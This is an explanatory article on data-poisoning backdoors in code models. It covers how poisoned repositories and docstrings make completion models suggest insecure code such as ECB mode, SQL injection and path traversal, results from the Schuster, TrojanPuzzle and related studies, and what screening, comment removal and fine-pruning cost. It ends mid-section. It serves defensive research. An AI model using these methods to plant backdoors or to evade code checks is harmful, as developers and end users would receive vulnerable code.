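# Trigger-phrase backdoors in code models and what data curation costs and achieves against them

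## How code models learn from public code, and what a backdoor is

A code model is a neural network trained on source code to complete, write, summarise or classify code. Many products are built on such models, including GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code inside a programmer's editor. The models learn largely from mined code, which developers collect in bulk from public repositories on hosting sites such as GitHub. Anyone can open a public repository or propose changes to someone else's, so an attacker may be able to get altered files into the training set. These files can give the model a backdoor, which is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a phrase, a code pattern or a context.

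Whoever builds the training set can partly defend against backdoors through curation. Curation covers every choice about which collected code to include, such as how to filter it by licence, quality and duplication. Screening is the part of curation that tries to find and remove poisoned samples, which are training examples that someone altered or wrote to plant a backdoor.

### From public repositories to a working model

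A neural network computes its output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during training. For each example, the training procedure compares the model's output with the output recorded for that example, computes a loss (a number that grows with the error) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, divides training into two stages. Pretraining uses a large general corpus and needs no hand-made answers, because the model learns to predict hidden parts of the text. Fine-tuning continues training on smaller datasets, each built for a particular task, such as describing what a function does.

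*Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows both stages at a small scale, for a programming language called Pharo. The project's team collected every GitHub repository with the Pharo topic label and the permissive open-source MIT licence, and split the repositories into two sets. The models learned Pharo's syntax and structure from the pretraining set, then used the fine-tuning set to practise filling the kinds of gaps in code that a programmer wants filled.

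Training at industrial scale takes more steps. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how a group at the Chinese company Alibaba took a pretrained general model and continued its training on trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The data included GitHub code in 370 programming languages, up from 92 for an earlier series. About 600 billion tokens were whole repositories, so that the model could learn how files depend on one another. The team then fine-tuned the model on selected examples, trained several specialist models, merged their abilities into one, and used reinforcement learning, in which the model's code is run and the result serves as feedback. Nobody reads a corpus of this size, since a person reading ten tokens a second without sleep would need about 1,900 years to read 600 billion tokens.

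Mined code is also used in fine-tuning. To make a model follow requests in plain language, developers fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and responses. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) describes one popular way of producing these pairs, in which an existing model is given real open-source snippets and writes the instruction that would have led to each. An attacker's code could therefore enter during either pretraining or fine-tuning. Most experiments poison the fine-tuning set. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023) give a practical reason for this in *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code*, which is that training from scratch takes a long time and pretrained models can be downloaded. The results of these experiments are less certain to hold for a backdoor planted in pretraining, where the poisoned samples are mixed with far more clean code.

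### What a poisoned sample teaches

A training sample for a code model often consists of an input and the output that the model should learn to give. In code summarisation, for instance, the input is a function and the output is its docstring, the explanatory text inside a program that does not run as code. In a poisoned sample, the input contains the trigger and the output is the target output, meaning whatever the attacker wants the model to produce. Hussain and colleagues point out that if the trigger already occurs in the input, the attacker only has to change the output.

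Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example with a small general language model that answers questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and the training data give the correct answer regardless. Khilar put a short, odd phrase in front of a fraction of the training questions and changed their answers to match the user's suggestion. Without the phrase, the model still answers about 88% of questions correctly, the same as before. When the phrase is present and the user suggests a wrong answer, the model repeats it almost every time.

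The arithmetic of training explains why one behaviour can change while the other stays put. Write *p* for the poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned samples as a share of all training samples. Training then drives down this quantity:

total loss = (1 − *p*) × average loss on clean samples + *p* × average loss on poisoned samples

If the trigger almost never occurs in clean code, learning to link it to the target output lowers the loss on poisoned samples and barely changes the loss on clean ones. Nothing in the loss calculation marks the poisoned samples as unwanted. These samples may also have little in common except the trigger and the target output, which makes that pairing their most reliable pattern. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, explain the effect of rare tokens similarly, arguing that a rare token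 binds more firmly to the target output because it has few competing associations in clean samples. A small proportion of poisoned samples, *p*, weakens the training signal for the backdoor but doesn't eliminate it, and a few samples can be enough even in a large training set.

Code models can also learn trigger-like associations when there is no attacker. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched normally trained code models for inputs that behave like triggers, in 44 combinations of model, task and target label, and found that such inputs were common. One cause was bias in the data. If a variable name appears mostly in functions with one label, the model can learn to use the name to predict the label. This makes screening harder, because a search for suspiciously strong associations will also find ones that no attacker planted.

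Researchers have begun to trace how backdoors work inside a network, so far mainly in models of ordinary language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, which switches the output from English to French when a short Latin phrase appears. The network has to detect the phrase, pass a signal through its middle layers and redirect the output at the end. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three sizes of the same model family and compared the ten components most involved in handling the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The overlap they report amounts to between three and six shared components. This suggests that a backdoor uses components the model needs anyway, so there may be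 no separate part to remove. It is unclear whether the same is true of a backdoor that makes a code model write faulty code.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor because developers score the model on inputs without the trigger, where it performs like a clean model. Guessing the trigger is generally infeasible. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows nearly six billion billion four-token phrases.

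### A fixed phrase, a family of patterns, or a natural context

The simplest trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that appears in every poisoned sample. Many experiments use a line of dead code, which the program can never execute, so that the altered function still works. A fixed trigger is easy for a model to learn, but it also leaves a repeated string in the data that screening can find.

An attacker can also use a family of similar patterns instead of one fixed trigger. A set of rules can generate a slightly different line for each sample, or a language model can write one that suits the surrounding code. Defenders then have no single string to search for. Wang and colleagues compared both kinds with a fixed trigger and found that they make the backdoor less reliable at the same poisoning rate.

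Some triggers occur naturally in a user's work. Hussain and colleagues describe triggers tied to files that carry the name of a certain developer or company, so that the backdoor activates only for that target. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the formatting style of the developer's own code as the trigger. It surveyed the 100 leading Python repositories on GitHub and found that 68% require contributors to follow a formatting style. In the strongest case, the backdoored model wrote code with a chosen class of security flaw in 95% of tests where the style was present. Its scores on two standard tests of programming ability fell by less than 6%.

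Tran and colleagues argue that the older kinds of trigger are impractical against code completion, because the input is code the developer has already written and the attacker has no easy way to insert a phrase into it. That objection is fair for completion but weaker for summarisation. Wang and colleagues consider a company that uses a code model to describe proposed changes for its reviewers. An outsider who proposes a change writes the model's input and can include the trigger, so a backdoored model could return a reassuring summary of harmful code.

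### Poisoned data and tampered models

In data poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor through the training data. The attacker controls only some of the training samples, while someone else assembles the corpus, chooses the settings and runs the training. In model tampering, the attacker changes the weights directly or runs the training, and then passes the finished model on. *Poison with Style* considers a tampering attacker who fine-tunes an openly available model and publishes it on a hosting site as a secure coding assistant.

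The distinction matters for curation because screening mined code can only stop poisoned samples in that code, and does nothing for a company that downloads a tampered model. An attacker who runs the training also has more control, since they can use as many poisoned samples as they like and check the result before release. Those who work through public repositories cannot be sure that a dataset builder will ever collect the altered code, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the poisoning rate in such an attack would probably be very low. An attacker could also alter a whole dataset and republish it, which gives full control of the rate, but developers seldom take datasets from sources they do not know.

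Of the 16 papers on backdoor attacks in the 2024 review by Chen and colleagues, 13 study data poisoning and 4 study tampering (one studies both).

### Measuring a backdoor and a screen

Suppose a training set contains a million samples, 100 of them poisoned. A developer screens the set, and a researcher separately tests a model trained on the unscreened version.

| Measure | Definition | Illustration |
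|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples as a share of all training samples | 100 of 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the target output | 830 of 1,000 = 83% |
| False trigger rate | Share of clean inputs on which the model gives the target output | 5 of 10,000 = 0.05% |
| Recall | Share of poisoned samples that the screen catches | 90 of 100 = 90% |
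| False positive rate | Share of clean samples that the screen wrongly flags | 9,999 of 999,900 = 1% |

The poisoning rate alone isn't enough to work out the number of poisoned samples. A hundred poisoned samples make up 1% of a set of 10,000 and 0.01% of a set of a million, so a study needs to give both the rate and the number.

Wang and colleagues compute the attack success rate and the false trigger rate with the same formula, the number of inputs that yield the target output divided by the number of inputs tried. They use inputs containing the trigger for the first rate and clean inputs for the second. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a low false trigger rate, since a backdoor that also activates on clean inputs is soon noticed. Hussain and colleagues found that studies define success inconsistently. The 2024 review counts an attack as successful only if a clean model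 would have given a different output. This difference matters most when the model chooses from a few labels. If a clean fault detector labels 60% of functions "safe", and "safe" is the target output, the simpler formula gives an attack success rate of about 60% with no backdoor at all. Using a fixed sentence as the target output avoids this problem, because a clean model would almost never write it by chance.

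The screen in the table has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 10,089 samples, but only 90 of them are poisoned, so its precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) is below 1%. Poisoned samples are so rare that even a small false positive rate flags far more clean samples than poisoned ones. The ten poisoned samples the screen misses may still be enough to plant the backdoor, so the attack success rate after retraining on the screened data is a better test of a screen than recall alone.

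Researchers measure a model's ordinary quality separately from how well a backdoor works. For models that pick a label, they use clean accuracy, the share of clean inputs the model labels correctly. For summaries, they often use BLEU, which scores how closely the model's wording overlaps with a human-written reference. For written code, they usually use pass@1, the share of programming problems the model solves on the first attempt.

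### What screening costs

The most obvious burden of data curation is the computing it requires. Wang and colleagues found one established screening method impractical on 300,000 samples because the computing it needs grows with the square of the number of samples, so ten times as many samples take a hundred times the computing.

Filtering also discards some clean code, and the false positive rate measures how much. A rate of 1% would remove roughly 6 billion tokens from a corpus of 600 billion. That might make little difference to a large general model, but losing clean code matters more for a model trained on a language like Pharo, which has far less public code to learn from. Discarding code can lower the quality of the model, as can defences that work on the model itself, such as pruning, which removes parts of the network in the hope of removing the backdoor with them.

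Curation also takes people's time, because some tools only flag suspicious samples and leave a person to judge them. One reviewer spending two minutes on each of the 10,089 samples flagged in the example above would need about eight working weeks.

Many defences also need something already known to be clean. The search for trigger-like inputs in *Securing Code Understanding* starts from a small set of clean samples. Khilar's method looks for traces of the trigger in the model's weights. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, though attackers who knew the method could defeat it. An auditor using it needs the original model from a trusted source and about five clean fine-tuned versions for comparison. The need for clean material is hard to meet with mined code, because someone must first establish that the reference code is clean.

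## The first poisoned code-completion models, 2020 to 2021

In the first research on poisoned code completion, *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues added altered files to a collection of public Python code and trained two completion models on it, both now long obsolete. The models recommended insecure settings to programmers. Schuster and colleagues presented the work in August 2021 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award.

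Goutham Ramakrishnan and Aws Albarghouthi studied backdoors in code summarisation at about the same time, but their attacker also altered the code given to the trained model. The attacker in *You Autocomplete Me* never changes the victim's code, so the attack depends on triggers that programmers write themselves.

### Two completion models and three insecure settings

The main attack is data poisoning through open-source repositories. The attacker does not need to know the model's exact design, but the model builder must collect the poisoned repository. Builders at the time usually picked repositories by their number of stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. About 600 stars put a Python repository among the top 5,000, and Schuster and colleagues considered stars easy to manipulate because any user can award one. They also tested model tampering by fine-tuning the finished model on the poisoned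 files.

One of the two systems was Pythia, which Microsoft had deployed in IntelliCode, a completion feature for its code editors. Pythia converts a program into a tree of its elements and predicts attributes, the functions and settings that belong to a software module. The other was GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI with over 100 million weights, which treats code as plain text. Several completion products at the time used its design. Schuster and colleagues trained their own versions of both on 2,800 popular Python repositories, which took 12 to 15 hours on one graphics card. GPT-2's first five suggestions included the correct attribute in 92.7% of tests, and Pythia's did in 88.5%.

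They chose three insecure suggestions, all of them mistakes that programmers already make:

- ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts each block of data separately. Identical blocks come out identical, so patterns in the original data remain visible.
- SSLv3, an outdated protocol for securing internet connections, which has known weaknesses.
- A low iteration count in password-based encryption. The software turns a password into a key by repeating a calculation many times, and too few repetitions make it cheap to guess passwords.

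Pythia could learn only the first two, because an iteration count is a number and Pythia predicts attributes.

### Attacking everyone, or one project

In an attack on all users, the trigger is the point in a program where the programmer chooses an encryption setting. Anyone who writes encryption code in Python will eventually reach that point.

A targeted attack also requires the file to contain text typical of a chosen project, developer or company, such as a copyright notice, an author's name or the name of an in-house module. The poisoned files train the model to give the insecure suggestion when this text is present and a secure one when it is absent. Schuster and colleagues examined more than 200 repositories and found that, in about 60% of them, three such features were enough to cover over half the files. Those features almost always appeared in fewer than 1% of files from other repositories.

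These attacks count as backdoors in the broad sense used here, although Schuster and colleagues say in the slides for their talk that they are not, because the attacker does nothing to the input. A model builder could notice an attack on all users more easily than a targeted one, since anyone who asks the model for an encryption setting would soon discover it. To discover a targeted attack, the builder would have to run the same check inside the victim's own code.

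### How the suggestions changed

Schuster and colleagues inserted the point of choice at random places in real Python files and recorded the models' suggestions. The table shows how often the insecure option came first, before and after data poisoning. The last column serves as a false trigger rate for the targeted attack, because the files it covers contain only half of the trigger.

| Model | Insecure suggestion | Attack on all users | Targeted attack, chosen projects | Targeted attack, other projects |
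|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 0% → 100% | 0% → 49.5% | 0% → 22.0% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| GPT-2 | Low iteration count | 0.6% → 77.4% | 0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |
| Pythia | ECB | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0% → 39.5% | 0% → 96.7% | 0% → 11.7% |

The attack on all users worked well on GPT-2 and unevenly on Pythia, which never learned to rank ECB first. The probability the models gave to the insecure option often rose less than its rank. For example, GPT-2 ranked the low iteration count first in 77.4% of files, but the average probability it gave that option rose only from 8.0% to 24.5%.

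Targeting specific projects through data alone was imprecise. GPT-2 gave the insecure suggestion first in roughly a quarter of files from projects the attacker had not chosen. These figures come from only nine target projects, three for each insecure suggestion.

An attacker who controlled the model could target chosen projects far more selectively than one who could only contribute public code. Tampering with the model made ECB the first suggestion in 73.6% of files from those projects and 0.3% of files from others. In case studies of three real projects, it raised GPT-2's confidence in the insecure option from 6% or less to at least 98%.

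Data poisoning did not reduce ordinary accuracy. The correct attribute was among GPT-2's first five suggestions in 92.6% to 92.9% of tests, compared with 92.7% before poisoning, and Pythia's score was just as stable. Tampering with the model itself lowered accuracy by up to about two percentage points. Accuracy fell more near the trigger, which a builder who checked only overall accuracy would miss. In tests on other attributes of the encryption module, the share of correct first suggestions fell from 60% to 50% on average, and for the module that handles secure connections it fell from 41% to 29%.

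Schuster and colleagues do not give the number of files in the training corpus, so the poisoning rate is uncertain. Their test repositories with more than ten files averaged 94 files each. If the training repositories were similar, the corpus held around 200,000 files. Each poisoned set had between 800 and 6,000 files, and each data-poisoning run combined two or three sets. That suggests a poisoning rate of roughly 2% to 8%, which is high for an attack through public repositories.

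### What the defences would have discarded

A set of 800 poisoned files came to about 180,000 lines of code, and only 1.5% of repositories were larger or had more files. A builder could therefore screen for unusually large repositories, but excluding those above 180,000 lines would remove about 42% of the code in the corpus. An attacker could also get around a size limit.

Software that measures similarity between programs did not help detect targeted attacks. It matched an average of 42 lines between a target project's files and the poisoned files, and 46 lines between the same project and randomly chosen files. Schuster and colleagues expected better results if a company searched the corpus for text that identifies its own code, but this would protect only that company, so each possible target would need its own search.

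They then tested two automatic screens, activation clustering and spectral signatures. Both look for training files whose representations (the numbers a trained model computes internally for each input) stand apart from the rest. The tests favoured the defender, who could use the attacker's poisoned files to set up each screen.

| Poisoned model | Clustering: false positive rate | Clustering: recall | Spectral signatures: false positive rate | Spectral signatures: recall |
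|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all users, ECB | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2, all users, SSLv3 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-2, targeted, ECB | 41.2% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-2, targeted, SSLv3 | 42.9% | 73.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Pythia, all users, ECB | 87.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 39.0% |
| Pythia, all users, SSLv3 | 33.6% | 100.0% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Pythia, targeted, ECB | 54.9% | 100.0% | 50.1% | 42.3% |
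| Pythia, targeted, SSLv3 | 44.5% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 100.0% |

The best result in the table is the last one for spectral signatures, which caught every poisoned file but would also have discarded 17,800 of every 100,000 clean files. In the worst result, the screen would have discarded 89,800 of every 100,000 clean files and still kept about one poisoned file in six.

Spectral signatures did no better than discarding files at random in six of the eight cases, since they flagged at least as large a share of the clean files as of the poisoned ones. Clustering always did better than chance, but it always discarded at least a third of the clean code. Both screens also need a model that has already learned from the suspect data, so the builder has to train again after screening the files. Schuster and colleagues report no such second round of training. It is therefore an open question how much quality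 a model would lose without so much clean code, and whether the remaining poisoned files would still plant the backdoor.

Fine-pruning, which repairs the model after training, worked better against the backdoor. The defender removes the least active parts of the network and then fine-tunes the rest on code known to be clean. On the GPT-2 models with poisoned data, the share of relevant files in which the insecure option ranked first fell from between 46% and 100% to 0.1% or less. Fine-pruning was less effective on Pythia, where the targeted SSLv3 attack still succeeded in a third of files, down from 96.7%. It also lowered the share of tests in which the correct attribute appeared among the first five suggestions, by about two percentage points for GPT-2 and seven for Pythia. Data poisoning had not lowered this share, so the repair would have been more noticeable to users than the attack.

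Static analysis might have been a better screen for this attack, because the poisoned files contain the insecure setting in plain view. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) recreated the attack with a different security flaw and found that an existing static-analysis rule identified every poisoned file. Such rules also flag honest mistakes, so an insecure setting is weak evidence of an attack, though a builder may be happy to lose the code anyway. Two of the three projects in the 2021 case studies already misused cryptography, as an anonymous reviewer of the paper pointed out. Static analysis is also much less useful when the attacker hides the insecure code in docstrings, as Aghakhani and colleagues went on to do.

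### Whether programmers accept the advice

An insecure suggestion does harm only if someone uses it, and the 2021 experiment did not test whether developers would. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 professional developers and a larger poisoned model with 6.1 billion weights. In an encryption task, ECB ended up in the code of three of the ten developers who had a completion tool, eight of the ten who had a tool that writes whole snippets from a description, and one of the nine who had no tool.

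Most people in the completion group started by looking for code on the web, so they relied less on the tool's suggestions. One of them had already chosen a secure mode but accepted ECB while trying to fix an unrelated error. With groups this small, the gap between three in ten and one in nine could easily be due to chance. The result for whole snippets is more convincing, and it matters more today because tools routinely write entire functions.

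### What two small models could not show

Most of the products around these models have been discontinued. Microsoft retired the IntelliCode extensions for its VS Code editor in November 2025 and now recommends Copilot instead, according to Real Python's *Visual Studio IntelliCode*.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how model size affects poisoning, because it used only two models, which differed in design and were trained on the same 2,800 repositories. A larger model might learn a rare association from fewer poisoned samples, or its much larger set of clean training code might outweigh those samples. The models also only had to pick a single setting from a short list, after ordinary program analysis had removed the options that could not fit, which is an easier test than getting a model to write several lines of insecure code.

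Aghakhani and colleagues later repeated the attack on models with 350 million and 2.7 billion weights, fine-tuning each on 80,000 files, of which 160 were poisoned. They drew ten completions for each prompt, and at least one was insecure for 41.9% of prompts on the smaller model and 35.4% on the larger. These percentages aren't comparable with the 2021 figures, because getting one insecure completion in ten is easier than getting an insecure completion ranked first. The attack also worked when the poisoned files included text identifying one developer and the prompts contained that text, but the team did not test whether other developers were unaffected.

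Tran and colleagues backdoored models of 14 to 70 billion weights with their formatting-style trigger, but they did so by tampering with the models, so their success does not show that an outsider could target a programmer as precisely through public code.

Screening files by their representations has not improved much with newer models. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, ran the 2021 attack and several successors on CodeGen, a family of open code models from Salesforce, and found that clustering still could not separate poisoned files from clean ones. Their method starts from a bad completion that a user has reported and searches the fine-tuning data for its source. In one test of the 2021 attack, with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, it missed about 1% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged 40 clean files (a false positive rate of 0.05%), few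 enough for a person to check all the flagged files in an afternoon. The search cost about $0.33 per reported completion, but it can begin only after a user has received a bad suggestion and recognised it as bad.

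## Poison in comments and docstrings: the TrojanPuzzle experiments

Static-analysis tools could have caught the poisoned files of 2021, but they usually skip comments and docstrings, which a code model can train on. Aghakhani and colleagues, from Microsoft and two American universities, tested whether poison placed there would still plant a backdoor. They released the study as a preprint in 2023 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

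The study compares three attacks:

- Simple, which follows the 2021 attack by Schuster and colleagues, puts the insecure code in live code.
- Covert puts it in docstrings.
- TrojanPuzzle also uses docstrings, but part of the insecure code never appears in any poisoned file.

### Four flaws and 160 poisoned files

The team collected 18,310 public repositories from GitHub and divided them into three parts. One supplied the material for the poisoned files and the test prompts, another supplied the clean training files, and the last served to measure the models' general quality. Each attack tried to make the model suggest code with one of four security flaws:

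- cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in the browsers of other people who visit a website
- path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to read from
- unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds data from an untrusted file in a way that lets the file run commands
- SQL injection, in which text typed into a form changes a command to the database

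All four were in the top 12 of a 2022 ranking of dangerous software weaknesses by MITRE, an American research organisation.

The two models were from the CodeGen family and had 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The poisoning rate was 0.2% (160 of 80,000 files), well below the 2% to 8% estimated above for the 2021 experiments.

For each flaw, the team made prompts from 40 real files that the model had not seen, cutting each off just before the line where the programmer had made the secure choice. The model wrote 50 suggestions for each prompt at each of three levels of randomness, and the team reported the level at which the attack did best. An attack succeeded "within ten" on a prompt if at least one of the first ten suggestions contained the exact insecure code. With 40 prompts per flaw, one prompt changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences for a single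 flaw mean little.

### Docstrings worked as well as live code

The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four flaws and over one, two and three epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set).

| Model and fine-tuning set | Suggestions counted | Simple | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights, 80,000 files | 10 | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| 350 million weights, 80,000 files | 50 | 56.88% | 54.58% | 38.54% |
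| 350 million weights, 160,000 files | 10 | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.00% |
| 2.7 billion weights, 80,000 files | 10 | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |

Moving the insecure code from live code to docstrings barely reduced the attack's success rate. Hiding part of that code halved the success rate within ten suggestions, though the gap was smaller within 50. Even before fine-tuning, the smaller model produced the path traversal flaw within ten suggestions for 12.5% of prompts and the SQL injection flaw for 2.5%. That is an average of just under 4% across the four flaws, so a small part of each figure is not due to the poison.

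Success rates varied widely between flaws. For path traversal, the best success rates within ten suggestions were 80% for Simple and Covert and 55% for TrojanPuzzle, while cross-site scripting was the hardest flaw for all three attacks. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to how rare the insecure code already was. The target code for cross-site scripting occurred only 7 times in the 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 times for path traversal and 87 for unsafe deserialisation. A rare target output therefore seems to make an attack harder, although a rare trigger makes it easier.

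Doubling the clean data halved the poisoning rate to 0.1%, but the success rates of Simple and Covert fell by only about six points, and TrojanPuzzle's barely fell. For path traversal, the team used up to 240,000 files, which lowered the poisoning rate to 0.067%, and the three attacks' best success rates were 77.5%, 80% and 55% respectively. The team argues that the poison only has to be present, because large models are known to memorise rare training examples. Over this range, the number of poisoned files seems to matter more than their share, which makes adding clean code a weak defence. The range is narrow, though, and a pretraining corpus holds far more code than 240,000 files.

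The larger model was slightly harder to poison on average. After one epoch, however, TrojanPuzzle succeeded more often on the larger model (26.88%) than on the smaller one (18.13%), so bigger models may learn an incomplete pattern sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are weak by current standards. On HumanEval, a standard test of 164 short Python problems, the smaller model solved about 5% on its first attempt.

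Poisoning had no consistent effect on general performance. After three epochs, the poisoned versions of the smaller model solved 14.63% of HumanEval problems within 50 attempts, while the clean version solved 17.68%, a difference of five problems. On the larger model, the poisoned versions did better, solving about 34.5% compared with 31.71% for the clean one.

Another limit is that TrojanPuzzle works only if the user's own file already contains a certain element. That element was present in 98% of the relevant files for cross-site scripting but only 37% for SQL injection. The conference's reviewers raised this as a concern, along with the low success rate. They also asked for a demonstration on a fifth kind of flaw, but the team could not provide one because they found no suitable real code to test it on.

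### Static analysis, phrase searches and duplicate filters

Static analysis needs a rule for the flaw. With such a rule, it catches Simple but misses Covert and TrojanPuzzle. It also can't detect poisoning when the target output isn't a flaw, as in Aghakhani and colleagues' example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own software over a rival's. Static analysis can miss insecure live code too. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) found that it missed poisoned samples and flagged clean ones in an attack that used no trigger.

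However, this screen does little harm to model quality. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran Semgrep, a static-analysis tool, over 4.4 million Python functions with 686 rules. It flagged 4.98% of the functions and found syntax errors in another 0.84%. The team fine-tuned one model of 1.3 billion weights on the full set and another on the set without either group. The first model solved 51% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt and the second solved 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of generated functions with a flagged fault fell from 5.85% to 2.16%. Only a fifth of the flagged functions had security problems, so a screen using only security rules would have discarded about 1% of the data.

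Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, found a similar rate with a different tool, Bandit, which flagged 6,965 of 113,811 Python functions, about 6%. They also trained a model on the remaining code but tested it on only five prompts, and most of its answers were wrong, so their study provides little evidence about quality.

In a dataset the size of TrojanPuzzle's, a tool that flags 5% of ordinary code would flag about 4,000 clean samples and at most 160 poisoned ones. A builder may be glad to lose most of those clean samples, though.

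A defender who knows the trigger or the insecure code can find the poisoned files with a simple text search, whether the poison is in docstrings or live code, and would lose few clean files. Of the three insecure snippets Aghakhani and colleagues counted, the most common occurred 504 times across all 18,310 repositories. TrojanPuzzle is harder to find this way because its poisoned files never contain the complete snippet, so the defender has to search for the part the attacker left visible.

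Builders of code models already run searches of this kind for another purpose. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes an open code model, reports searching the training data for docstrings and solutions from standard tests, so that the model could not learn the answers in advance. Python had the most matches, and 558 Python files were removed. A builder facing an unknown attacker would not know exactly which text to look for, as StarCoder's builders did.

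A defender can remove near-duplicates without knowing the flaw or the wording. This might have worked well here, since the 160 poisoned files were near-copies of only ten originals. Aghakhani and colleagues did not test it, but argue that an attacker could make the files different enough to get past such a filter. TrojanPuzzle needed several versions of each file, and the team copied the files for the other two attacks only to keep the comparison fair. They note that a real attacker using Simple or Covert might do better with more originals and fewer copies. It is unclear whether ten files would be enough to plant the backdoor if a filter kept one from each group of copies.

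### What it costs to drop comments

A builder could keep out poison of the Covert and TrojanPuzzle kind by deleting all comments and docstrings before training, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. The builder wouldn't need to know the flaw or the trigger phrase. But the model would lose whatever it would have learned from the deleted text, which could be considerable for a tool that writes code from plain-language descriptions.

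The most direct measurement comes from bug fixing. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026) fine-tuned two code models to correct faulty Java methods, once with comments in the training data and once without. They tested every version on code with and without comments. The table shows how often each model's corrections exactly matched the programmer's.

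| Comments in training data | Comments in test code | CodeT5+ (220 million weights) | DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.26% | 5.57% |
| Yes | No | 2.78% | 5.09% |
| No | Yes | 3.73% | 7.90% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.80% | 12.77% |

Dropping comments from the training data does no harm if users' code has no comments, and the models even did slightly better. But when the code did have comments, dropping them from training reduced correct answers by more than half for CodeT5+ and by more than a third for DeepSeek-Coder. These losses are close to a worst case, because the comments in the experiment were more helpful than those usually found in mined code. Fewer than 20% of the original methods had any comments, and many of those comments were poor, so the team had a language model write new ones. The model worked from the corrected version of each method, so its comments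 could hint at the answer.

Other studies find smaller or less consistent effects. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) did 3,331 fine-tuning runs on altered versions of a dataset, including one without comments. Nearly every alteration lowered performance, but changes to names and comments did less harm than changes to code structure. Leaner versions of the data often worked about as well as the original for general reasoning and mathematics, but not for writing code, the main job of a code model. They graded the code with a language model instead of running it, so small differences are uncertain.

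*Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) reports that most models improved when their training data included comments, but that some got worse. In *Code Needs Comments* (2024), adding fuller comments to the training data raised one model's HumanEval score by about six points but brought no substantial gain on a second programming test.

Comments also affect a model while it is writing code, and their content matters far more than their form. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models comments written by stronger ones and let them continue with the code. Comments that described a correct solution raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points, more than random text of the same length did. The experiment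 involved no training, so it does not show what a model would lose if its training data had no comments. But it suggests that the explanation is the useful part of a comment, and a builder could try to keep it while removing any embedded code.

Some dataset builders already do something similar to improve quality. Improta and colleagues deleted example code from docstrings but kept the sentences describing each function, and their fine-tuned models still scored about 50% on HumanEval, compared with 39% for the original model. They did not test the filter on poisoned data. A cruder filter discards every sample that contains commented-out code. When Vitale and colleagues did this, they lost 106,487 pairs of faulty and corrected methods, nearly as many as the 116,372 that remained after all their filters. Deleting only the embedded code would therefore probably preserve much more data.

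Scanning the embedded code with static-analysis rules would discard even less. It should catch Covert, which contains the complete insecure code, but a rule that looks for that complete code would still miss TrojanPuzzle.

Developers can also scan the model's suggestions. Yan and colleagues point out that a model poisoned by Covert or TrojanPuzzle writes undisguised insecure code, which static analysis can find. Their own attack, CodeBreaker, removes much of this protection by disguising the insecure code, which can then pass both static-analysis tools and language models asked to look for vulnerabilities.

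### Repairing the model with fine-pruning

Aghakhani and colleagues also tested fine-pruning, the repair that had almost eliminated the backdoors in GPT-2 in 2021. They removed the 4% of units in one type of layer that were least active on 10,000 clean Python files, then fine-tuned the model on the same files. They had enough computing resources to test only one flaw, path traversal, on the smaller model.

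They then repeated the repair with ten poisoned files among the 10,000 supposedly clean ones. The table shows attack success within ten suggestions.

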